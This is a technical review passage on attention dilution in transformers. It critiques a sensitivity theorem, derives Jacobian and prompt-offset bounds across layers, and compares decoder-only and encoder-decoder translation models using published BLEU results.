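The proof shows that $\lVert J_{ij}\rVert \le C p_{ij}$. It then treats the attention weight as a random number between 0 and 1, with an average of $1/N$ in the first case and $1/(N+i)$ in the second, and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a bounded random quantity is likely to exceed its average.

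The theorem's first weakness is its assumption that the input tokens have an average weight of $1/(N+i)$. That is always the average over all $N+i$ tokens, but assuming it for the input tokens in particular means assuming, in the terms of the previous section, that the input has no score margin over the continuation, positive or negative. With 100 input tokens and 1,000 continuation tokens, a margin of 2 gives the average input token more than four times the assumed weight, and a margin of −2 gives it about a seventh. The theorem therefore assumes much of what an account of dilution would have to establish. *LaPA²* makes the same assumption to derive a prefix share that falls in inverse proportion to length, but describes the assumption as a simplification.

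Even if the assumption holds, the bound hardly changes with length. For $N=20$ and $\delta=0.5$, the square root is 0.83. As $i$ goes from 0 to 180, $1/(N+i)$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, but the whole bracket falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. These bounds hold with a probability of at least 75%. Higher confidence requires a smaller $\delta$, which makes the square root larger. Above about 86% confidence ($\delta$ below about 0.37), the square root alone exceeds 1, so the theorem adds nothing to the fact that an attention weight cannot exceed 1. Reducing the square root to 0.05, the value of $1/(N+i)$ at $i=0$, would lower the guaranteed probability to about 0.5%.

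Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may fail in extreme cases because it holds only with high probability. The larger problem is that Hoeffding's inequality, as they use it, depends only on the range from 0 to 1 and ignores how small the average is. Markov's inequality uses the average and works much better here. Under the same assumption, it gives

$$p_{ij} \le \frac{1}{\delta^2\,(N+i)}$$

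with probability at least $1-\delta^2$. For $\delta=0.5$, this limit falls from 0.2 at 20 tokens to 0.02 at 200. Fixing the probability argument is therefore easy, but the assumption of equal average weights remains.

The constant $C$ causes a separate difficulty. It contains the norms of whole matrices, with one row per token. If each row has length at most $R$, the norm of a matrix with $N+i$ rows can be as large as $R\sqrt{N+i}$. The proof multiplies two such norms, so $C$ could grow in proportion to $N+i$ and cancel the $1/(N+i)$ completely. Assuming that the norms stay bounded hides this possibility. (The proof also omits the factor $1/\sqrt d$, but this only changes the value of $C$.)

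The theorem compares upper limits on sensitivity, and a smaller upper limit does not imply a smaller sensitivity. In the constructed example above, an upper limit proportional to the attention weight falls from the start, while the sensitivity doubles before it declines.

### A bound that does fall with length

The first step of the proof survives these objections, and the compact Jacobian makes it stronger. Suppose that every vector entering the layer has length at most $R$. The average $\bar x_i$ is then no longer than $R$ either, so the difference $x_j-\bar x_i$ has length at most $2R$. It follows that

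$$\lVert J_{ij}\rVert \le p_{ij}\,\lVert W\rVert\left(1+\frac{2R^2\lVert A\rVert}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Everything after $p_{ij}$ is now independent of the number of tokens. In practice, the rescaling described in the previous section provides the limit $R$. The limit is needed because Kim and colleagues prove that standard attention has no finite sensitivity bound over all possible vectors. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that small attention weights suppress the corresponding entries of the Jacobian when the projections and hidden states are bounded.

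The previous section gave a ceiling on each attention weight that falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the total number of tokens. Combined with the Jacobian bound, this ceiling shows that one layer's sensitivity to any fixed input token must approach zero as $n$ grows. Fu and colleagues sought this conclusion, and the argument here reaches it without relying on a probability or assuming equal average weights. However, the ceiling may be too loose to restrict anything at realistic lengths, and the conclusion has the same weakness.

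If the parameters and vectors are the same, adding the continuation to the softmax multiplies the weight of every input token by $M_i$, the attention mass that remains on the input. The value path shrinks by exactly this factor, but the weight path does not, because $\bar x_i$ also changes. Researchers can therefore calculate how much dilution shrinks the value path from measured attention, without any theorem about averages. But real encoder-decoder and decoder-only models learn different parameters, so researchers cannot predict from this comparison alone which of them will depend more on its source.

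Hankemeier and Schilling also avoid the assumption about averages, but they do it by averaging the Jacobian norm over every position in a sequence of length $T$, which makes the average attention weight exactly $1/T$. They obtain an upper bound proportional to $1/T$ on the influence of one time step on another. A token's influence on its own next hidden state does not fade this way, because the residual connection carries the token's vector past the attention step. The typical token therefore loses direct influence as the sequence grows, but an early input could lose more or less than that.

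Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested whether attention weights track influence in a trained model, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 85 documents. For each input token, they averaged the attention it received over heads and output positions, weighting each head by the size of the vector it would write from that token. They compared this average with an estimate of the token's influence on the model's output scores, taken from the Jacobian of the whole network. The average rank correlation was 0.635, or 0.534 without weighting by vector size. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but they are a poor substitute for measuring it.

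Maiorca and colleagues removed the average trend with position before computing the correlation. Their result therefore shows that a token with more attention than others at similar positions tends to have more influence. It cannot show how quickly influence falls with distance, which is the trend that matters for dilution. They also checked whether the heads' contributions cancel when the layer adds them together. In four finished models, the norm of the combined value-path Jacobian was at most 17% below what it would be if the heads' contributions were perpendicular, so there was little systematic cancellation.

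An attention layer as a whole can become more sensitive to its input as the text grows, even while each late output depends less on any single input token. If many queries attend to the same token, changing that token moves many outputs at once. Castin and colleagues measured this whole-layer sensitivity as the norm of the Jacobian of all outputs with respect to all inputs, on texts of up to 100 tokens. The norm grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ with text length $n$ in the layers of BERT and of an untrained GPT-2. In pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the size of the token vectors varied with sequence length.

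### The perturbation test

Fu and colleagues also measured the layer's response directly. They added a small random vector $\Delta x_j$ to a source vector entering the attention layer, recorded the change $\Delta z_i$ in the output at each generation step, and divided the length of $\Delta z_i$ by the length of $\Delta x_j$. In the decoder-only model, this ratio fell as generation continued. The encoder-decoder model did not show the same decline, and the decline was milder in a modified decoder-only model with an extra attention step that reads only the source.

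This is better evidence than the theorem because it concerns how trained models respond and does not depend on an upper bound. The comparison models also make some other explanations less likely. If outputs simply became less responsive at later steps, the encoder-decoder model should have shown the decline too. The modified model is a closer comparison because it keeps much of the decoder-only design, but it also differs in its position encoding and in how source tokens attend to one another.

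However, the test uses random perturbations, so it measures a typical response, while the paper defines sensitivity as the largest response in any direction. The weight path responds only to the part of a perturbation that lies along $A y_i$, and a random vector in hundreds of dimensions has only a small component in any one direction. With 512 dimensions, as in the original Transformer, a bracket with a norm of 9, like the one in the constructed example, would typically raise the response to a random perturbation by only about 8% over the value path alone. For the two paths to contribute equally, the weight path would have to be about 23 times as strong as the value path along $A y_i$.

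Unless the weight path is that strong, the ratio measured at the layer's output is close to the attention weight multiplied by a constant that depends on $W$, so it falls mostly because attention falls. This confirms that dilution weakens the direct response to a typical small change, but it is only weak evidence about the rarer directions in which attention itself would shift. A meaningful change to the source, such as a different name or a negation, may well lie in one of those directions.

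The sequences were also fairly short, since the paper's main experiments translate individual sentences. The measurement stops at the output of one attention layer, so it leaves out influence relayed through earlier continuation tokens.

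## Did dilution explain why decoder-only models trailed encoder-decoder models?

Dilution was probably a minor cause. When Fu and colleagues gave a small decoder-only translation model an extra attention step that reads only the source, most of its deficit disappeared. But changes that keep the shared softmax closed the gap about as well, in their experiments and in other groups' work.

### The partial attention model

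Fu and colleagues trained translation models from scratch on IWSLT'14, a small benchmark, in 13 directions between English and seven other languages. The decoder-only models had six layers, while the encoder-decoder model had six in the encoder and six in the decoder. Like most language models, the decoder-only models learned to predict the whole sequence, including the source text.

In the *partial attention* design, each layer first applies ordinary attention over the source and the translation together. A second attention step then takes its keys and values only from the source positions, so the translation can't dilute it, just as it can't dilute cross-attention in an encoder-decoder model.

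The full model, PALM, makes three other changes unrelated to dilution. Source tokens can attend to each other in both directions, position numbers restart at the first word of the translation, and an extra embedding marks each token's language.

The scores below are in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

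| Model | Source-only attention | Parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | yes | 47.1M | 31.86 |
| Decoder-only | no | 29.3M | 30.45 |
| Decoder-only, source read in both directions | no | 29.3M | 31.43 |
| Decoder-only with partial attention | yes | 35.6M | 31.57 |
| PALM | yes | 35.6M | 31.91 |

Partial attention alone recovered 1.12 of the 1.41 points that separated the plain decoder-only model from the encoder-decoder model. The gap was much wider on WMT'16, a larger dataset covering Czech and Romanian, where the encoder-decoder model averaged 21.8, the decoder-only model 17.1 and PALM 21.0.

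The WMT'16 comparison has no result for partial attention alone, so we don't know how much it contributed to the improvement. The paper's text says that PALM did better on this dataset without the training loss for predicting the source, but its table gives 21.0 with that loss and 19.0 without it. If the table's two rows were swapped by mistake, PALM recovered less than half of the gap.

Decoder-only models sometimes outperformed encoder-decoder models. Fu and colleagues also tested data-to-text generation, in which a model turns structured facts into sentences. On the WebNLG dataset, the plain decoder-only model scored better than the encoder-decoder model on all five metrics, with a BLEU of 0.629 against 0.616 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On the E2E dataset of restaurant descriptions, it scored better on four of the five metrics. On the WITA dataset, it scored better on three, but its BLEU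 was lower, at 0.382 against 0.427.

The paper attributes the decoder-only model's lead to the loss for predicting the source, which gives the model extra training in the output language when the source and output are in the same language. Without that loss, the model's BLEU on WebNLG fell to 0.607, below the encoder-decoder model's. Changing the training objective alone could therefore reverse the ranking, even though the softmax stayed the same.

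For summaries of news articles, the encoder-decoder model scored higher on two of three word-overlap measures. Fu and colleagues attribute this to dilution because the articles are much longer than the summaries. But dilution should be weaker when the input is much longer than the output. With equal attention scores, a 400-token article still receives 94% of the attention after 25 tokens of summary, while a 20-token sentence receives only half after 20 tokens of translation. If dilution were the main problem, it should do more harm in translation than in summarising.

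### Errors late in the sentence

Dilution should cause more errors later in an output, so Fu and colleagues also measured errors by position. Their *hallucination ratio* is the share of words at a given position that neither appear in the reference nor align with any source word. They judged alignment by how often two words occur together across sentence pairs. The ratio stayed between about 5% and 7% in all models. It was highest in the plain decoder-only model, and the gap between that model and the others widened after position 50. Adding partial attention lowered the ratio.

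This is weak evidence, because the IWSLT'14 translations averaged only about 21 tokens. Few can have reached position 50, and those that did came from unusually long sentences.

Word precision, the share of words at each position that appear anywhere in the reference, ranged from 0.64 to 0.67. The decoder-only model was slightly better than the encoder-decoder model at early positions and worse at later ones.

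A generally weaker model would probably trail from the start. The causal mask doesn't explain the pattern well either, because it gives the first source words the least context, and these usually correspond to the first words of the translation. Dilution fits better, but so does the build-up of mistakes, since each model was continuing its own translation. Feeding every model the same reference translation would have helped separate the two explanations.

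The third piece of evidence is that the decoder-only model stopped early. Its translations averaged 21.45 tokens, compared with 21.80 with partial attention, 21.85 for the encoder-decoder model and 22.57 for the references. At these averages, BLEU's length penalty lowers the score by about 5.1% without partial attention and 3.5% with it. That difference amounts to about half a BLEU point, or nearly half of the improvement from partial attention.

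Fu and colleagues conclude from these lengths that dilution makes the model stop early, because it gets less and less information about what to write. Even if they are right, word choice improved less than the BLEU scores suggest.

### Better encoding of the source

A decoder-only model can read its source in both directions if the causal mask is removed within the source and kept everywhere else. In this design, often called a *prefix* model, the source and the translation still share one softmax, so attention to the source dilutes as before. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the design recovered 0.98 points of the 1.41-point gap with no extra parameters.

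Partial attention did slightly better, but it added 6.3 million parameters and another attention step to every layer. The experiments did not include a model with an equally large extra attention step over the whole sequence. Such a model would have shown whether restricting the step to the source mattered or the extra capacity was enough.

The two changes also seem to overlap. If their gains added up, a model with both would score 32.55. PALM has both, along with two other changes that helped when tested alone, but it scored 31.91. The two changes may partly fix the same problem, or gains may become harder to achieve as scores rise.

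Depth is another confound. *Is Encoder-Decoder Redundant for Neural Machine Translation?* (Gao, Herold and colleagues, 2022) had already tested different depths on the German-to-English part of IWSLT'14, using a model with a single stack of layers for source and translation. With 5 layers, this model scored 33.5, compared with 34.9 for an encoder-decoder model with six layers in each half. With 10 layers it also scored 34.9, and with 15 layers, which gave it the same number of parameters as the encoder-decoder model (36.9 million), it scored 35.0.

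Gao and colleagues also tested the causal mask. Their best result with the mask on the source was 34.4, compared with 35.0 when source tokens could attend in both directions. On WMT'16 English-to-Romanian, the scores were 25.6 with the mask and 26.2 without it, and the encoder-decoder model scored 26.0. Fu and colleagues had found a gap of 4.5 points on this pair, 20.4 versus 15.9.

The two studies prepared their data differently, so their absolute scores aren't comparable. Even so, the gap was 4.5 points in one and 0.4 in the other, which is hard to attribute to a softmax that both decoder-only models share. However, Gao and colleagues searched over several training settings for the single-stack model and reported the best result, which favours it slightly. They expected no problem from the longer softmax, because softmax is good at giving irrelevant positions almost no weight.

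Larger experiments gave a similar result. In *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained encoder-decoder models with 1 to 26 layers in each half and compared them with decoder-only models of the same size. Design mattered most in small models. On English-to-French, prefix models and encoder-decoder models reached similar quality as they grew. Models with a causal mask on the source did worse, and those also trained to predict the source were still clearly worse at the largest sizes.

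In that study, Zhang and colleagues compared the models separately on the shortest, medium and longest sentences of the English-to-French test set, with about 376 sentences in each group. If dilution caused the gap, decoder-only models should fall further behind on long sentences, but the ranking of the models changed little. The study measured how well each model predicted a reference translation, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The test covered only single sentences, so dilution could still matter in documents.

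The strongest alternative explanation comes from multilingual translation. *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked whether the hidden states of source tokens looked more like the source language or the target language. In an encoder-decoder model, these states mostly resembled the target language by the end of the encoder. In a prefix model, this happened only in the last two layers, so the translation had few layers in which to use the converted representation.

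Qu and colleagues therefore built a two-stage decoder-only model with 12 layers. The first six process only the source and a tag naming the target language. The translation joins in the last six, where a single softmax covers everything. These are the BLEU scores on TED-19, a set of translated talks in 19 languages:

| Model | From English | Into English | Pairs not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
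| Encoder-decoder | 25.46 | 28.31 | 12.32 |
| Decoder-only, causal mask on source | 22.54 | 24.14 | 7.33 |
| Decoder-only, source read in both directions | 24.00 | 26.97 | 8.18 |
| Two-stage, causal mask on source | 25.47 | 28.88 | 13.56 |
| Two-stage, source read in both directions | 25.53 | 28.76 | 14.26 |

The two-stage model matched or beat the encoder-decoder model in every column, even with a causal mask on the source. Yet in every layer where the translation reads the source, attention is still split between the source and the translation. On OPUS-100, a larger dataset with 95 languages, the two-stage model that read its source in both directions came within about 0.3 points of the encoder-decoder model on language pairs seen in training. Ordinary decoder-only models of the same depth were 1.2 to 3.0 points behind.

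These results show that a decoder-only model can catch up with encoder-decoder models on sentences without any protection against dilution. They don't rule out a small effect of dilution, since the two-stage model has half as many layers with a shared softmax.

### Reliance on the source in encoder-decoder models

Encoder-decoder models also rely relatively less on the source as they write. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method that divides a prediction among all the tokens that led to it. They start from the score of the model's preferred next token, set to 1, and pass it backwards through the network. In an ordinary layer, if neuron $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it receives this relevance (leaving out bias terms):

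$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{\max(0,z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j .$$

The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the shares of the source and of the translation written so far always sum to 1. Attention and normalisation layers need an approximation, and the rule ignores negative contributions. Voita and colleagues chose this rule because a version that included negative contributions gave patterns that looked unreasonable, which is a fairly subjective reason.

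They applied the method to an English-to-French model, using 1,000 sentence pairs with source and translation lengths fixed at around 20 tokens. The source's share fell as the translation proceeded and dropped sharply at the token that ends the sentence. Dilution in cross-attention can't be the cause, because all cross-attention goes to the source. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer translation leaves less doubt about which source words to use next, but requires more care over fluency.

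Part of the fall also follows from how the share is defined. At the first step there is no translation to rely on, so the source's share is 100% and can only stay there or fall. The share can fall even if changing the source would have as much effect as before, so the result is compatible with the perturbation test in the previous section, which measured an absolute response and found no comparable decline in the encoder-decoder model.

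Training changed the source's share considerably, even when the architecture stayed the same. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source. Voita and colleagues also replaced the start of the translation with words from an unrelated sentence. Even one such word greatly reduced the source's share at every later position.

They link this to *exposure bias*. In training, a model continues only correct partial translations, but in use it must continue its own, mistakes included. A training method that scores whole translations sampled from the model avoids this mismatch, and the model trained that way kept the highest source share when continuing random words. Replacing 10% of the translation's tokens with random ones during training also raised the share.

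A later paper, *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), adds random noise to the embeddings of either the source or the translation so far, and records how much the probability of the next token varies. This measures each side's contribution separately, so one can fall without the other having to rise.

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) instead split the output of each attention block into one vector per contributing token. The closer a token's vector is to the whole output, the larger its contribution. Multiplying these contributions through the layers gives totals for the source and the translation. These totals describe the final hidden state, not the probability of any particular word.

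With this method, Ferrando and colleagues found that an encoder-decoder model can largely ignore its source. They inserted an unknown-word token into German-to-English translations and kept the cases where the BLEU score fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source contributed less to these hallucinated translations. In a multilingual model, the source also contributed much less when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect that a low-resource language in the output disturbs the model in a similar way, but they did not confirm this.

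The source's end-of-sentence token helps to explain how a model can ignore the source text even though that text receives all of the cross-attention. In almost every layer, attention to this token correlated strongly with how much of the layer's output came from the translation so far. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model uses the token to skip the source, much as other heads use an attention sink. The 2021 study had found that this token and the final punctuation mark have value vectors close to zero, so attending to them adds little to the output.

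### Comparisons of larger models

The pattern from translation also appears in general-purpose language models. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on 13 tasks without examples in the prompt. At 8 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder model averaged 59.7 and the decoder-only model 58.3. When they let the decoder-only model's input tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning, its average rose to 63.0. With examples in the prompt, the encoder-decoder model averaged 61.3, the original decoder-only model 59.0 and the modified one 62.5. The modified model scored highest in both settings, and it used a single softmax for input and output.

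A separate encoder looked more useful on very long text. Zhang and colleagues pretrained both designs on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The decoder-only models predicted text about equally well up to 4,096 tokens, but then got worse quickly, and the larger ones got worse faster. The encoder-decoder models got worse more gradually, although they were often weaker below 4,000 tokens.

To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the models 512 tokens of input followed by 7,680 tokens of continuation. At later positions, both designs put a smaller share of attention on the five most recent tokens, and the drop was larger in the decoder-only model. By contrast, the encoder-decoder model's cross-attention stayed on much the same subset of input tokens. This could help the model use distant information, but the researchers leave the cause open.

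In their measurements, attention spreads away from recent text, which is a different problem from an early input losing its share. The worst deterioration also came at more than twice the length used in training, and the two designs had different training objectives.

Decoder-only models now translate much longer passages than those in the early experiments. In *Salute the Classic* (2025), Pang, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate German into English. The models handled sentences of about 80 words and documents of up to 512 words. Pang, Ye and colleagues list long sentences as a problem that is largely solved for these models but unsolved for conventional encoder-decoder models. The comparison isn't a fair test of the architectures, because the Llama models were far larger and had far more pretraining, but it does show that a shared softmax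 doesn't prevent good translation at several hundred words.

Recent arguments for a separate encoder are often about speed and memory. *Beyond Decoder-only* uses a large language model as the encoder and attaches a conventional translation decoder. The combination matched or beat a range of baselines in translation quality, ran 2.4 to 6.5 times as fast, and needed 75% less memory for stored keys and values. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general-purpose work, but says the older design still has advantages in structured tasks where input and output are clearly separate.

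## What happens to the input's influence across many layers?

In a model with several layers, a late token can get information about the input without attending to it directly, by attending to earlier continuation tokens that already contain some of that information. The input can therefore still influence the output when its share of attention is small. In most current decoder-only models, its influence on any given next token must still approach zero as the continuation grows, but the proof of this provides very little information about realistic lengths.

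### Direct path and relay

Suppose that the German text addresses its reader as *Sie*, the formal word for "you", and that a second version uses the informal *du*. The English translation has "you" in both cases. In the first layer, the English token "you" attends to the German, and its hidden state takes up some information about which form the German used. In the second layer, a later English token can get this information in two ways:

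- Direct path: German *Sie* → later English token.
- Relay: German *Sie* → English "you" (layer 1) → later English token (layer 2).

Relaying information through an intermediate token takes at least two layers. Before the first layer, the vector for "you" depends only on the token itself, so it has no information about the German to pass on. With $L$ layers, information can pass through up to $L-1$ intermediate tokens before it reaches the newest one. The output of an attention layer is a weighted sum over tokens, so Xiang can split it exactly into a part from the input and a part from the continuation.

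Relay differs from influence through the wording because it carries information in the hidden states that need not be visible in the text. If the switch to *du* made the model write "mate" instead of "sir", that would be influence through the wording, and the difference would be visible in the English text.

### Counting the paths

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, bounded the influence of an early token by a sum over all the routes it can take. Let $h^{(0)}_j$ be the starting vector of token $j$ and $h^{(L)}_n$ the final hidden state of the newest token $n$. Then, in slightly tidied notation,

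$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_n}{\partial h^{(0)}_j}\right\rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{j=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=n}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}}{\beta_\ell}+\mathbf 1[k_\ell=k_{\ell-1}]\right).$$

Each path has one token per layer, and the causal mask prevents it from moving to an earlier token. A step to a later token contributes that layer's attention weight $a^{(\ell)}$ divided by $\beta_\ell$, a constant that represents normalisation. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the path stays at the same token, which the residual connection allows without any attention. The constant $C$ depends on the feed-forward networks and normalisation.

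In a model with $L$ layers, the newest token has only one path to its own final hidden state, while a token $d$ positions earlier has $\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$ paths to that state. With three layers, that is 66 paths for a token 10 positions back and 501,501 for a token 1,000 positions back. Barbero and colleagues conclude that early tokens have more opportunity to preserve their information. They call the loss of sensitivity to particular tokens *over-squashing*, a term from the study of graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to pass through a bottleneck. In a decoder-only model, the bottleneck is the newest token's final hidden state.

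More paths do not automatically mean more influence, because each path multiplies several small weights. Uniform attention makes this easy to calculate. The newest token reads token $j$ directly with a weight of $1/n$. It reads it through an intermediate token $k$ with a weight of $\tfrac1n\cdot\tfrac1k$, and summing over all the possible intermediate tokens gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k\approx\frac1n\ln\frac nj .$$

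In a text of 1,000 tokens, the relay total is about three times the weight of one direct read for token 50, and about a twentieth of that weight for token 950. Relay therefore helps early tokens more, but its advantage over the direct path grows only logarithmically with length, while the factor $1/n$ keeps shrinking.

The bound simplifies the network by replacing layer normalisation with constants and treating the attention weights as independent of the input. Fixing the weights removes the weight path of the single-layer Jacobian, through which a change in a token redistributes attention. The bound therefore covers only the influence carried by the value paths, and the full sensitivity could exceed it. It also adds up the sizes of the paths' contributions, although some of them may cancel in a real network.

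A test on Gemini 1.5 fits the prediction that early tokens fare better. Barbero and colleagues asked the model for the first digit of a sequence that began with a zero and continued with ones, or for the last digit of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero. The model found the first digit considerably more easily. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 improved performance significantly, so the model could still recover the zero with a suitable prompt. Alternating ones and zeros also seemed to help, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem.

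### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

Relay can also do harm, because if every token keeps absorbing information from all the others, their hidden states become more and more alike. Barbero and colleagues (2025) call this *over-mixing* and argue that attention sinks, whose value vectors add little to a head's output, protect models from it. They found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that starts the text.

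If a sink took 80% of the attention at every step, the direct path would keep 20% of its weight, a relay route through one intermediate position would keep 4%, and a route through two would keep 0.8%. Sinks should therefore weaken relay more than direct reading. This is only a rough guide, because heads differ greatly and those that carry information about the input may give the sink much less attention.

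To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and followed the change through the hidden states of Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, but removing the marker may also break the model. In small models they trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from the model malfunctioning more generally.

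The training experiments avoid this problem by comparing models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Attention sinks were almost absent at a context of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones, although validation losses were similar. This fits the idea that models need to limit mixing between tokens more strongly in longer texts, but it doesn't establish that over-mixing is why sinks form.

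### Depth favours early tokens, length works against them

Each extra layer lets information pass through one more intermediate token on its way to the output, which shifts influence towards the start of the text. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in networks with attention layers but no residual connections, every token's final state comes to depend only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity.

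Real models don't collapse in this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the analysis. It gives each layer a number between 0 and 1 for the share of its output that comes from attention rather than from the residual connection. In this model, the collapse happens if and only if these numbers add up to infinity over infinitely many layers. At finite depth, the causal mask moves influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards recent ones.

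The resulting influence profiles are often U-shaped, with a low point in the middle of the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared predicted and measured influence across 30 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to make the two match. This distance was 0.09 when the theory included residual connections and 0.62 when it didn't. However, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) finds that neither causal masking nor residual connections force the U shape on their own.

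All this may seem to contradict dilution, since an early input gains influence with depth. The two fit together because dilution concerns growing length, not growing depth. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for uniform attention that shows how. In a network of $L$ layers without residual connections, a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through a long text has an influence density of $(\ln\tfrac1x)^{L-1}/(L-1)!$ on the newest token. Integrating this over the first $P$ of $n$ tokens gives the input's share of the total influence:

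$$\frac Pn\sum_{m=0}^{L-1}\frac{\left(\ln\frac nP\right)^m}{m!}.$$

For an input of 100 tokens, the shares are approximately:

| Layers | 1,000 tokens in all | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 97% | 68% | 10% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 78% |

With a fixed number of layers, the input's share of the influence goes to zero as the text grows. The share goes to one as layers are added for a fixed text, because the sum approaches $n/P$. The last row also shows that a limit may be a poor guide to practice, because in this idealised network the first 100 tokens would still have most of the influence after a million tokens.

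Residual connections greatly change how influence is distributed, because they keep much of it at the newest token. With them included, Chowdhury's theory predicted the ranking of positions by influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with a rank correlation of 0.99. Switching off rotary position encoding made almost no difference. After pretraining, the broad U shape remained, but with sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents. Uniform attention therefore describes an untrained network well but is only a baseline for a trained one.

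### Xiang's theorem

Xiang asks what happens at fixed depth when attention is not uniform. The theorem concerns the *prompt offset*, which is the difference between the hidden states of two runs at the same continuation token, when the runs have different prompts but the same continuation. The length of this difference after layer $l$ at the $t$-th continuation token is $\delta_l(t)$. Unlike a Jacobian, the offset measures the effect of a full-sized change, such as a different word or a different prompt.

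The proof begins by bounding the offset at one layer in terms of the offsets at the layer below:

$$\delta_l(t)\;\le\; K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(t)\;+\;\frac{K_2}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)\;+\;\frac{K_3P}{t}.$$

$P$ is the length of the longer prompt, and $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ depend on the model but not on $P$ or $t$. The first term is the difference already present at the same token, which persists through the residual connection and alters the token's query. The second term is relay, which occurs when the token attends to the continuation so far, whose hidden states already differ between the two runs. The third term is the direct path, which shrinks as $1/t$ because of the ceiling on attention for bounded scores.

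The rest of the argument applies this inequality one layer at a time:

- Before the first layer, the two runs have identical vectors at the continuation tokens, so $\delta_0=0$.
- After the first layer, only the direct term is left, so the offset is at most a constant times $P/t$.
- In the second layer, relay averages $P/j$ over all $j$ up to $t$. The sum of $1/j$ grows as $\ln t$, so the average is of order $P\ln t/t$.
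- In the third layer, relay averages $P\ln j/j$, which gives another logarithm: $P(\ln t)^2/t$.

Every further layer adds at most one more logarithm. After $L$ layers, this gives

$$\delta_L(t)\;\le\;\frac{C_L P}{t}\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}.$$

The constant $C_L$ doesn't depend on $P$ or $t$. With $q=K_1+2K_2$, it is at most $K_3\,(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{L-1})$.

For any fixed depth, $t$ eventually outgrows every power of $\ln t$, so the offset must approach zero, though it can do so slowly. With 12 layers, going from 1,000 to 10,000 continuation tokens lowers the right-hand side by a factor of only 2.8.

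The theorem requires softmax attention over the whole text and normalisation at the start of each attention and feed-forward step, as current models usually have. This normalisation keeps the attention scores bounded. The proof also assumes that the vectors entering normalisation never come close to zero length (after subtraction of their mean, in models that do this), because rescaling a very short vector could turn a tiny difference between the two runs into a large one. Xiang checked 80 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that the assumption held by a wide margin in Pythia-160m, but by a small one in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. These checks don't prove that it holds for every text.

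### A case with an exact solution

An upper bound could be far too pessimistic about relay. To see whether the logarithms are real, Xiang solves a simplified model in which attention is uniform and layer $l$ multiplies whatever difference it reads by a fixed gain $g_l$. The two prompts differ by one unit at every prompt token, and this difference stays the same through all layers. The inequality then becomes an equation:

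$$\delta_l(t)=\delta_{l-1}(t)+\frac{g_l}{P+t}\left(P+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)\right).$$

In a two-layer example, each layer has a gain of 0.5 and the prompt has 100 tokens. At $t=900$, the newest token attends to 1,000 tokens, a tenth of which belong to the prompt, so the first layer produces an offset of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. The residual connection carries this 0.05 through the second layer, which attends to the prompt again and adds another 0.05. The second layer also attends to the 900 continuation tokens. Their first-layer offsets sum to about 115, so relay through these tokens adds $0.5\times115/1{,}000\approx0.057$, for a total of about 0.157.

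| Continuation tokens | From direct reads | From relay | Offset | Relay's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0.586 | 15% |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 36% |
| 9,900 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0215 | 53% |
| 99,900 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 63% |

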